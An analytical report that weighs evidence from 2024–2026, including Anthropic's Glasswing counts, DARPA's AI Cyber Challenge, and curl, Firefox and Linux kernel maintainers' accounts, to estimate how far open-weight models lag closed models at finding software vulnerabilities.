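Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) lists 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published that year. His total is higher than the 230 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard because he also searches GitHub advisories, Linux kernel commits and CVE records for credits to Anthropic. It is probably the better measure of how many of Anthropic's finds have reached the public catalogue.

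Garrity's other figures need more care. He says that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the same number as the result of seven months' work. The dashboard's total on the same date was 629. Some of the difference may come from how the ledger works, because Anthropic reveals a finding's project and bug type only when its disclosure period ends.

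Garrity also found about 1,650 ledger entries marked as duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a bug that matches another of its own findings, so the rise mostly shows that Claude had found the same bugs more than once and that Anthropic had been counting them separately. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after removing the duplicates. Garrity took the rise as confirmation of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. That would have been important evidence about the lag, because it would mean that other finders, perhaps with other models, were reaching the same bugs within months. A bug that somebody else already knew about can instead be marked "withdrawn", and there were 419 withdrawn entries, including findings that Anthropic retracted for other reasons.

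Rediscovery by others seems to be increasing, though. Anthropic says that a bug one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, and gave this as a reason for cutting its disclosure deadline, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45. A list of rediscovered bugs, with the second finder's model and date, would be some of the most direct evidence of a lag.

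The shorter deadline could also add two months to a lag measured from the publication of serious flaws, without any change in the models.

### What the partners found

By far the largest claim comes from Glasswing's partners. After the first month, Anthropic said they had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. The total given in October was at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities of all severities, found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scanning had found about 5,500 more by October.

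The figure of 129,000 vulnerabilities comes from a survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 organisations supplied data, an average of about 3,900 vulnerabilities each, and that more than 9,300 patches had been released. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high, because most partners aren't in the survey.

Companies can judge flaws in their own software well, and they have less reason than a model's developer to exaggerate them. But much of this code is private, so nobody else can check their judgments or try the same search with another model. The partners may also count differently, with one including every weakness its engineers agreed to fix and another only those an attacker could use. The figure is evidence that Mythos models are useful to large companies with generous credits. It can't be used to compare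 Mythos models with open-weight models, because no similar group of companies has reported searching its private code with an open-weight model.

Some of Anthropic's own findings also predate the launch of Glasswing. Its dashboard, which pools findings from different Claude models, goes back to 1 November 2025, five months before the launch, so an older model may have made some of them.

### Mixed and unnamed models

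When Chrome fixes began to rise sharply in the spring, SecurityWeek could not tell which AI model Google had used, because Google has access to Mythos as a Glasswing partner. Google partly answered the question in July, saying that early in 2026 it had built a harness that used Gemini to search Chrome's code (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*). Its findings included a 13-year-old flaw that could let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer.

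Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined, and SecurityWeek attributes the increase to the Gemini harness. Gemini probably found a large share of them, but the total is only an upper limit on its finds because it includes all security fixes in the two versions. People and ordinary testing tools also find Chrome bugs, and Google's account doesn't rule out some help from Mythos.

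XBOW, the company whose automated tests Sonatype credited with three CVEs, deliberately combines models. In 2025 it described an "alloy" method, in which two models take turns within a single investigation so that one can produce ideas the other would not. One of its pairs was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are closed, so a find by that pair can still be counted as a closed-model find and dated by the newer model's release. XBOW changes its models as better ones appear, and has also tested Mythos Preview, which it called a "significant step up over all existing models" on its benchmark for attacks on websites. A find credited only to XBOW could therefore come from any of several generations of models.

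Less is known about NOVA, a Palo Alto Networks system, because Unit 42 did not name the "frontier" models it uses. Palo Alto Networks has certainly used Mythos, since it is a Glasswing partner and SecurityWeek reports that Mythos helped it find dozens of flaws. It is unclear whether those flaws were found through NOVA, or whether NOVA includes any open-weight model. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models available, which in 2026 were closed, but the word alone is not enough to classify NOVA's finds by model type.

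### Developers report their own models

Google announces vulnerabilities found with Gemini, OpenAI announces those found with GPT-5, and Anthropic announces those found with Claude. Each developer has good reason to use its own model, because it gets early access, pays less to run the model than a customer would, and benefits when the public hears what it can do. But all three companies keep their best models closed, so almost every well-documented find comes from a closed model. This would be true even if open-weight models were nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities.

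Heelan's find is a partial check on this bias, because he had no product to promote and still chose a closed model. But this was one person's choice in 2025, when the open-weight alternatives were weaker.

Developers of open-weight models have less control over publicity about vulnerabilities found with their models. Once the weights are public, an outsider is as likely as the developer to make the first notable find, as when Niels Provos found a new vulnerability with Z.ai's GLM 5.1. No Chinese laboratory or security company runs any of the programmes described here, although Chinese laboratories have released many of the strongest open-weight models. Chinese companies can't use Claude, so they have more reason than American ones to search their code with open-weight models. Their absence is therefore a serious gap in the evidence for estimating the lag, and it doesn't show that they have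 found nothing.

The closed-model find used as a benchmark should also have involved a similar degree of human direction. If a researcher points an open-weight model at suspicious code and it finds a new bug, that find should be compared with Big Sleep's in October 2024 or Heelan's in May 2025, when people also chose the starting point. Comparing it with Mythos's unsteered searches in 2026 would make the lag look up to 18 months shorter than it is.

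The table lists the programmes by date and shows who confirmed the bugs they found, because a bug that SQLite's developers fixed and one that a company verified in its own code are not equally strong evidence.

| Programme | Date | Model | Closed or open-weight | Confirmed finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, first find | October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 1, fixed by SQLite's developers |
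| Heelan's Linux kernel test | May 2025 | o3 | Closed | 1, fixed by kernel developers |
| Big Sleep, first batch | August 2025 | Gemini, version not given | Closed | 20, checked by a Google expert |
| Aardvark | October 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 10 CVEs |
| Anthropic's open-source search | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | More than 500, checked by internal and external reviewers |
| Anthropic and Mozilla | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 22, confirmed by Mozilla |
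| Codex Security | March 2026 | OpenAI frontier models | Closed | 792 critical findings claimed, outside confirmation not given |
| XBOW | To April 2026 | Changing mix, has included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed where known | 3 CVEs in Sonatype's count |
| Glasswing partners | April to July 2026 | Claude Mythos models | Closed | At least 129,000, verified by the partners |
| Chrome harness | To July 2026 | Gemini, version not given | Closed | At most 1,072, fixed by Google |
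| NOVA | 2026 | Several frontier models | Not stated | Not separated from the company's other finds |
| Anthropic's scanning, including Glasswing | To November 2026 | Mythos Preview and other Claude models | Closed | 6,009 judged valid by outside firms; 629 reported bugs patched |

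## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and the models its teams chose

Unlike the AI developers, the seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) had no model to sell and could choose among several companies' models. All seven chose closed models to look for vulnerabilities.

DARPA ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Each team built a "cyber reasoning system", a large harness that had to find vulnerabilities in open-source software, prove they were real and patch them. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction.

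### The rules

Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They studied the code of all seven systems and the competition's database. The group includes the organisers and members of three finalist teams, including the winning team, which gave it unusually good access but also an interest in the competition's reputation.

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final after a semifinal at DEF CON, a hacker conference (DARPA, 2024). The scored final began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report on its system. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

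The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of these by hand so that models could not have seen them in training. *AIxCC curl details* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a task for which the organisers added support for a new protocol to curl. Thirty of the flaws came in challenges that gave the system a specific code change to check, while the other 33 could be anywhere in a project.

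Teams could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to six for a correct patch, and up to seven more for correctly matching their inputs, patches and bug reports. They lost points for slow or inaccurate work. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to systems that crashed or stalled, in two cases probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. The final ranking is therefore a poor measure of how well each team's models found flaws.

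### What the teams found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal. They patched 43, or 68% of the 63. DARPA first put the number of planted vulnerabilities at 70, so the percentages in early coverage are lower.

The rise from 37% to 86% doesn't measure how much the models improved in a year. The teams had another year to develop their systems and received far more credits from the AI companies. The flaws and most of the projects also differed.

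The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 6 in C projects and 12 in Java projects. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of them. In the semifinal, the systems had found only one real vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues report 25 real vulnerabilities in ten projects for the final. They withhold the details to protect users while maintainers prepare fixes, and they do not explain why their count differs from DARPA's.

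The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, including the cost of patching, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count. DARPA's average of about $152 per task is much lower because Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, counts each success separately in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, so one triggering input or one patch is a "task".

### The models they used

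Carney lists the three models each team used most. The table adds Zhang and colleagues' description of how each system searched and what it spent on language models during the final.

| Team, in order of final score | Three most-used models (all closed) | How it searched for flaws | Spending on language models | Open-weight model in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | Fuzzing and AI agents | $29,400 | Fine-tuned Llama, for patching |
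| Trail of Bits | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | Fuzzing and AI agents | $21,100 | None |
| Theori | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | Mainly AI agents, with fuzzing | $11,500 | None |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | Mainly AI agents, with basic fuzzing | $12,200 | None |
| Shellphish | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Fuzzing and AI agents | $2,900 | None |
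| 42-b3yond-6ug | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Fuzzing, with some inputs written by models | $1,100 | None |
| Lacrosse | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | Fuzzing, with some inputs written by models | $600 | None |

The lists of most-used models don't always show where teams spent the most money. Team Atlanta's list contains only OpenAI models, but the team spent about $20,000 on Anthropic's models and $6,600 on OpenAI's. The list probably counts queries, which would rank a cheap model that handled many small requests above an expensive one that did the harder work. Across all seven teams, about 94% of the spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI.

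All seven teams used closed models to find and patch flaws. Most also used them for triage (deciding whether a suspected flaw is real). Trail of Bits was the exception because it accepted a bug report only when an input triggered the flaw.

Team Atlanta was the only team to run an open-weight model in the final, and no team used one to look for vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta fine-tuned Meta's Llama, or trained it further, to pick out the code that its patching agents needed to see. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) identifies the model as Llama 7B, but its descriptions of other teams' methods are guesses based on interviews, made before those teams' code came out. A second team also fine-tuned an open-weight model but left it out of its final system.

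Any language model that helped find one of the 18 real flaws was therefore almost certainly closed. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues name a model for any of these flaws. Carney credits Team Atlanta with finding the most real flaws, Theori with the most in Java and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain with the first in C, but each team's system used at least three models. The systems also ran fuzzers, which may have found some of the flaws without a model's help.

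### How much fuzzing could explain

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on the planted vulnerabilities three times and counted every flaw that any run found. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competitors' systems found 54, including 32 that the fuzzers also found and 22 that they missed.

Those 32 can't all be credited to fuzzing, because a language model may have found some of them first. The organisers also made many of the flaws in Wireshark and two other projects easy to find so they could test patching there.

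Language models were probably the main reason that teams found the 22 flaws beyond the fuzzers' reach. Some of these flaws appeared only when the program received a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, or data that it first had to decompress. A fuzzer's random changes usually make such input invalid, so it doesn't reach the flaw. A model can read the code, work out the format and write a script that produces a suitable input. Three teams added little besides language models to basic fuzzing, and all three found several flaws that the fuzzers had missed. However, 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges that gave the system the code change to check, which is much easier than searching a whole project. Google gave Big Sleep similar help in 2024.

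The scores for discovery alone are a reason not to give the models too much credit. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points, second to Team Atlanta's 79.6, and spent less than 4% as much on language models. It relied on fuzzing and used models in supporting roles, such as writing starting inputs. It benefited from Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stalling partway through, but its result still shows that a team could do well at discovery with very little use of a language model. A Georgia Tech article summarised in Team Atlanta's *Latest News & Coverage* describes even the winning system as "a fuzzer enhanced with large language models".

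It is harder to tell how much the models contributed to finding the 18 real flaws. Two-thirds were in Java, where ordinary fuzzing did badly on the planted flaws, which suggests that models helped with many of them. But Java projects tend to have poorer starting inputs for fuzzing, so earlier fuzzing may have missed easy bugs. When existing fuzzing has already missed a flaw, as Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports for Big Sleep's first SQLite find, that is some evidence that the model contributed. This evidence is weaker here because the organisers added some of the projects to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, for the competition. A fuzzer with a large budget could find new bugs on its own in code that few people have fuzzed before.

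### Why the competition says little about the lag

Teams could have used only open-weight models. *Direction for Detection* (2024) says that the rules limited outside access to approved commercial models but let teams run open-source models locally. The paper predates the final, but Team Atlanta's use of Llama shows that local models were still allowed.

The teams had little reason to try open-weight models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits to develop its system for the final, so the low price of open-weight models mattered little. No team used up its language model budget during the final. Zhang and colleagues add that fine-tuning an open-weight model was expensive and uncertain, and that suitable training data was hard to get. The teams probably expected closed models to work better in 2025. But since the closed models were free to them, they would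 have made the same choice even if the gap had been only a few weeks.

Weaker models may have been enough. Trail of Bits avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed that mid-tier ones would suffice if its software divided the work into well-defined steps. An open-weight model of similar ability might have done just as well in the same system, which would imply a short lag. Nobody tested this in the final, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a separate track for open-source models to a future competition.

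The competition doesn't give a reliable starting date for the lag either. The real flaws found by June 2025 would show that closed models could find such flaws without human help only if the models, and not the fuzzers, had found them. The lag could then be counted from that date to the first similar find with an open-weight model. The organisers chose how hard the planted flaws would be, so Lbath and colleagues treat those as benchmark evidence, not as discoveries in real-world software.

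### What the systems have found since

All seven teams released their code, and the AIxCC archive links to it. In principle, anyone can now run the missing test by putting an open-weight model into one of the systems.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than six months after the competition, the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. The teams had built them for a cloud environment that no longer existed, and Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common platform that runs on an ordinary local machine and moved Atlantis to it. They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity.

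Chin and colleagues credit the ten bugs to Atlantis as a whole, so, as with the 18 real flaws from the final, it is unclear how much each model or the fuzzing contributed. Their platform could help resolve this because it sends all language-model requests through one gateway and enforces a spending limit for each system. Researchers could run Atlantis on the same projects with a closed model, then with an open-weight model on the same budget, and finally with no language model to see what the fuzzers find alone.

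Some of the people behind Shellphish's system have since used newer closed models in a different set-up. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, found with Claude Opus 4.6 and fuzzing. More than 20 of the bugs have CVEs so far. One had gone undetected through over four years of fuzzing and code review because it appeared only when two parts of the networking code ran at almost the same moment. The model identified the related functions and directed the fuzzer to concentrate on them, which then triggered the crash. The group also searched Apple's operating system, Windows drivers, firmware and web applications, using only Claude and GPT models.

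## What open-source maintainers report

The maintainers of curl and the Linux kernel say that AI vulnerability reports suddenly became much better in early 2026. Neither they nor Mozilla has published a comparison of reports from closed and open-weight models. Their verdicts are still more reliable evidence than a finder's own count of vulnerabilities, because maintainers decide whether a report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or no bug. They also have to fix whatever they accept, so they have little reason to accept a weak claim.

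On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all as low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem. That is close to the 94.2% that outside firms judged valid among Anthropic's reviewed candidates. But only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, so counting valid findings gives a total about eight times as high as counting accepted vulnerabilities.

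Maintainers' standards also change. curl's maintainers, overloaded with reports, had begun to reject flaws that were very unlikely to affect a real user, including some they would once have accepted as low severity. Stenberg says this partly explains the 11%. Acceptance rates from different months are therefore a poor guide to whether models improved.

### From false reports to too many real ones

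Stenberg used to complain about the quality of AI-generated reports. Curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, attracted many AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist. The project ended the payments at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls the move to GitHub a mistake. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, but did not bring back the rewards.

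The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to around March in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). According to the summary of his figures in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the number of reports had doubled again, and the share that curl confirmed had returned to about 15 or 16%. By autumn, Stenberg said that every recent report had involved AI to some extent and that invented flaws had practically disappeared.

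Ending the rewards probably helped, since people no longer had a reason to send in guesses. But it can't be the whole explanation, because respondents to a poll by Stenberg described the same change in dozens of other projects, including Linux, Firefox and Django.

The load eventually became too much for curl's maintainers, and they refused all vulnerability reports in July. A flaw found that month could not enter curl's normal process until August, which can add as much as a month to any lag measured from report dates. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub. This should make these flaws easier to date, because the public can see when a report arrived, often weeks before curl publishes the CVE record.

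### Mythos and other tools on curl

Before Mythos, curl's maintainers had used AI tools from OpenAI (Codex Security) and the security companies AISLE and ZeroPath. Stenberg says these tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. The Mythos report of 6 May added just one accepted vulnerability. It also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives among them.

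Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. He acknowledged that it might be slightly better and might do better on other software.

Stenberg himself pointed out the obvious objection, that the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* (2026) summarises a debate among security experts, some of whom thought the result reflected the maturity of curl's code more than the limits of the model. A reader asked Stenberg whether he could run Mythos on an older version of curl, so that it could be tested on the same bugs as its predecessors. That would have been a much fairer comparison, but Stenberg left it to others.

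The scan may also have been too shallow. Stenberg did not know how many tokens it had used. The report described its method as "hand-driven analysis", with several agents reading files in parallel. Cloudflare tested Mythos on its own code and found this kind of set-up inadequate. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) estimates that one agent session, even with helper agents, can usefully cover about 0.1% of a 100,000-line codebase. The estimate is rough, and the curl report claimed far wider coverage, but the estimate is a good reason not to treat one scan as the limit of what Mythos could find.

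Others soon reported flaws that the scan had missed. AISLE says that Stenberg's post about Mythos set off a wave of research (*AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl*, AISLE, 2026). Curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. One was 25 years old, so it was almost certainly in the code that Mythos had scanned. By its own count, AISLE found six of the 18, and researchers using Anthropic and OpenAI models found one each (*Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, Paganini, 2026).

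On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports by the next day. Fort (2026), who works for AISLE, says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that curl accepted six flaws reported that week, all of low severity. Fort presents this as a six-to-zero win and as evidence that the system around a model matters more than the model.

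The one strength of Fort's comparison is that Stenberg published Mythos's zero count before AISLE had any results. But Fort does not name AISLE's model or state what the search cost, and nobody has said how thoroughly Mythos searched.

Three weeks later, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a high-severity use-after-free in curl. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, notes that curl had published only two other high-severity CVEs since 2021. If the flaw was already in the code in August, the empty result from Mythos was a poor guide to what Anthropic's tools could find. A better harness, a newer model or more attempts could explain the difference, and Stenberg does not know which model OSS Scanner uses.

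| Search of curl in 2026 | Model named | Reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | Claude Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 |
| AISLE, August | None | 29 on the first count | 6 |
| OSS Scanner, September | None | 1 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | None | 45 | 5 |

Only the first row names a model, so any comparison by type of model leaves out the 35 CVEs that AISLE found in curl over about a year. AISLE has found more CVEs in curl than anyone else, and 35 is a substantial number to leave out for a project that had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November.

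### Firefox and two generations of Claude

Among maintainers, Mozilla gives the clearest comparison of named models. It reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from Opus 4.6 two months earlier (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

That is a twelvefold increase, but not all of it is due to the model. Anthropic's researchers did most of the first search, while Mozilla's staff ran Mythos through their own pipeline. Mozilla has not published results for Opus 4.6 in that pipeline. But Opus 4.6 and other tools had already removed some of the easier bugs, which makes the Mythos total more impressive.

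The severity of the 271 vulnerabilities is also disputed. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) found more than 40 CVEs in the Firefox 150 advisory, only three of them credited to Claude, and inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor. This inference is weak because Mozilla's "rollup" CVEs each group several bugs. Mozilla itself said that any one of these bugs in such a well-protected browser would once have justified a red alert, according to heise's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI*.

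Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 bugs. Similarly, in Stenberg's experience, AI tools in general find new examples of familiar mistakes rather than new kinds of vulnerability. If so, Mythos's advantage on Firefox was mainly the number of bugs it could find. An open-weight model might then find its first confirmed Firefox vulnerability soon after a closed model did, but take much longer to match the closed model's total.

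Mozilla compared two versions of Claude, both closed models, so its result measures progress between those versions. Estimating the capability lag from this comparison would also require an open-weight model to search the same code.

### The Linux kernel

Willy Tarreau leads development of the web traffic software HAProxy and helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes him as saying that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years ago. This rose to around ten a week over the next year, an increase Tarreau attributes entirely to worthless AI reports. Since the beginning of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the kernel team had to bring in more maintainers to cope.

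Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, described an even more sudden change. In the interview that Willison quotes, he said "the world switched" about a month earlier. He told The Register that nobody seemed to know why, according to PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs*. Perhaps many tools had improved at once, or more people had started looking.

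According to these statements, the change came between January and March, before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. Very few people had access to Mythos by then, so models that anyone could use probably produced most of the good reports. Opus 4.6, released in February, is an obvious candidate, but neither Tarreau nor Kroah-Hartman names it in these accounts. Some reporters could have used open-weight models. If Kroah-Hartman's second explanation is right, the models may have been able to produce good reports for some time before maintainers noticed.

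Tarreau also began to see duplicate reports every day, with different people reporting the same bug, possibly using different tools. By May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was complaining that duplicates had made the security list almost unmanageable. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* reports his argument that bugs found with AI are practically public already, since other people can find them too.

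Duplicate reports would be excellent evidence about the lag if they named the models used. If a closed and an open-weight model found the same bug a week apart, we would know that both could find it at about the same time, without having to judge whether two different bugs were equally hard. But nobody has published a list of duplicate kernel reports that identifies the models used.

More reports have led to more CVEs. Linux kernel releases typically fixed about 500 CVEs each, but by August the figure was approaching 2,000, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Most were low-priority flaws, often in old or obscure drivers. The kernel project assigns CVEs far more freely than curl does, so a kernel CVE is weaker evidence of a serious vulnerability than a curl CVE.

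The private security list's maintainers have written a narrower standard for what counts as a security bug. *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026) gives some of the exclusions, such as flaws in unsupported kernels and problems that only someone with administrator rights could cause. Most of the bugs people send to the list are not security bugs by this standard. A model can therefore find a real bug but wrongly label it a vulnerability, as happened with 36 of OSS Scanner's 45 reports to curl.

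Kroah-Hartman remains critical of the tools. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, he says even the "best" models are wrong a quarter of the time. He doesn't name those models on the slide, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for closed models.

### Cloudflare's comparison in one harness

Cloudflare came closer to a controlled comparison by running several models through the same harness. It had been testing other models on its code before it received Mythos through Project Glasswing and ran it on more than fifty of its own repositories. Cloudflare owns most of the code it searched, so its engineers could judge the findings much as maintainers would.

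The harness first maps a repository and divides the search into narrow tasks, each covering one kind of attack in one part of the code. About fifty agents work at the same time and can write and run tests. A separate agent then tries to disprove each finding, and another checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside the system. Cloudflare found that having a separate agent review the findings removed much more noise than asking the first agent to check its own work.

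The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs as Mythos but were worse at proving that a bug was dangerous. They often described a promising flaw well without showing whether an attacker could use it, whereas Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a more serious attack. Mythos's reports also contained fewer vague claims, so engineers could decide more quickly whether to fix a reported bug or dismiss it.

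This suggests that Mythos was further ahead in exploit development than in vulnerability discovery. But the evidence on discovery is thin because Cloudflare gives no counts, and "a fair number" could mean a third of the bugs or nearly all of them. Cloudflare also used Mythos to adapt its harness to the model's strengths. If it ran the other models in the adapted version, the test would have favoured Mythos.

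Cloudflare calls the other models "frontier models" without naming them. Elsewhere it mentions Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as examples of generally available models with extra safeguards, but it does not say that it compared them with Mythos. It also does not mention an open-weight model. A company with this harness could easily add one, and a count of the bugs that both types of model found would be far more useful for estimating the lag than Cloudflare's general description.

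### Why maintainers rarely know the model

Maintainers usually see a finished report, which reveals little about the model that produced it. Stenberg recognises AI reports by their language, length and detail, but he can't tell from these whether the reporter used Claude or an open-weight model. The harness makes the model even harder to identify, because it can check a finding, add a working test and rewrite the text before anyone at curl sees it. When Kroah-Hartman saw AISLE outperform other tools on Linux in August, he wrote that he had "no idea" what it was doing differently.

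Maintainers also have more urgent things to ask for than the name of the model, which doesn't help them confirm a bug or fix it. Tarreau wrote new guidance on AI-assisted kernel reports that covers their length, formatting and assessment of impact. He explained that reports usually meet the kernel's standards when the reporter has checked both the bug and the proposed fix, while unchecked reports waste maintainers' time. Kroah-Hartman approved the change in a reply on the kernel mailing list.

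Some kernel developers even doubt that the tool is worth recording. *Re: Stop false review statements* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes a discussion of Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the kernel. One developer objected that a closed tool's analysis would mean nothing to him when he read the project's history a year later. Another replied that Sashiko's code was open source, but acknowledged that its public service ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model. The discussion is a rare case of kernel developers naming the model, but it concerns the review of new changes, not a search for old vulnerabilities.

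Kroah-Hartman comes closest to comparing closed and open-weight models. In his June 2026 talk, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, he advises companies to run open models on their own machines. He calls them all "good enough" and says they will find or fix almost all issues. If he is right, open-weight models had little or no lag by June on the ordinary bugs that make up most kernel reports.

But this is his personal opinion, and he gives no test results or model names. Much of his argument is about privacy, since a company that uses a model over the network has to send its code to someone else. Open models could be the right choice for that reason even if closed models found more bugs. His surprise at AISLE's results two months later suggests that "almost all" was too generous, because AISLE was finding kernel bugs that other tools had missed.

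Under Stenberg's post about Mythos, a commenter who described bugs that "we" had found in HAProxy saw no point in running such a large model before using local ones to catch the more visible problems. Once the local models produced only false positives and trivia, a model like Mythos might be worth trying. This advice makes sense if local models can find the easier bugs but may miss some of the harder ones. The lag would then be short for easier bugs and longer for harder ones.

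## New vulnerabilities found with open-weight models

Open-weight models have found new vulnerabilities in real software, and by April 2026 a maintainer had confirmed some of them. Few cases are documented, and most accounts leave out information needed for a comparison with closed models, such as the name of the software, the number of failed attempts or the maintainers' verdict.

### GLM 5.1 and an eighteen-year-old flaw

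Provos published the fullest account on 29 April 2026. He developed the IronCurtain harness while using Claude models. In its first practical test, on the old OpenBSD flaw, the harness didn't keep the agents on track, and Provos had to steer part of the work by hand. He then improved the prompts and the journal, and writes that the next investigations ran without manual steering.

They found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. Provos describes two of these finds. Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in a media framework, although fully reproducing it took some human guidance. Provos then ran the same harness on a different library and rerouted every request for a Claude model to GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers. He changed nothing else in the set-up.

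GLM 5.1 found an integer truncation flaw that had been in the library for eighteen years. Truncation happens when a program stores a number in a space too small for it and loses part of it. In this case the number affected how the library allocated memory. The model chose which parts of the code to examine, wrote test programs for them and produced an input that triggered the flaw. A sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, confirmed the type of flaw. Provos chose the library but reports no intervention in the search.

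GLM 5.1 did not establish how serious the flaw was, so Provos examined it with Claude Opus 4.7, which he considered the stronger model for analysis this deep. With Opus, he showed that an attacker could read and write memory beyond the intended limits. He called the flaw a serious remote risk because many internet-facing systems use the library. Cloudflare saw a similar split between finding bugs and proving them dangerous when it compared Mythos with other models.

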